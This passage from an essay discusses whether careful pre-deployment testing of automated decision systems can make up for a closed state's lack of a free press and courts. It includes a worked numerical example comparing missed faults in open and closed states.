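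A slow rollout in a closed state would be the most informative case. China's automatic air monitors come closest, but they don't make decisions about people. China has run hundreds of policy trials, though mostly in places where they were likely to succeed. Without an example of a closed state honestly testing a decision system before general use, nobody can say how far careful testing would make up for the lack of a free press and courts.

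To see why the answer matters, suppose a proper check before general use catches 80 per cent of serious faults. Suppose also that outside critics catch 80 per cent of the remaining faults in an open state but only 20 per cent in a closed one.

| Serious faults that nobody catches | With a check | Without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Open state | 4% | 20% |
| Closed state | 16% | 80% |

On these numbers, a closed state that runs the check would miss fewer faults than an open state that skips it. Skipping the check would also add more missed faults in the closed state, 64 in every 100 compared with 16, because it has few other ways to catch them. But the example assumes that the check works equally well in both states. If the officials who run it are afraid to report a bad result, or choose only the richest cities for the trial, the closed state's check might catch 30 per cent of faults instead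 of 80. The closed state would then miss 56 per cent of faults even with the check, far more than the open state would miss without one.
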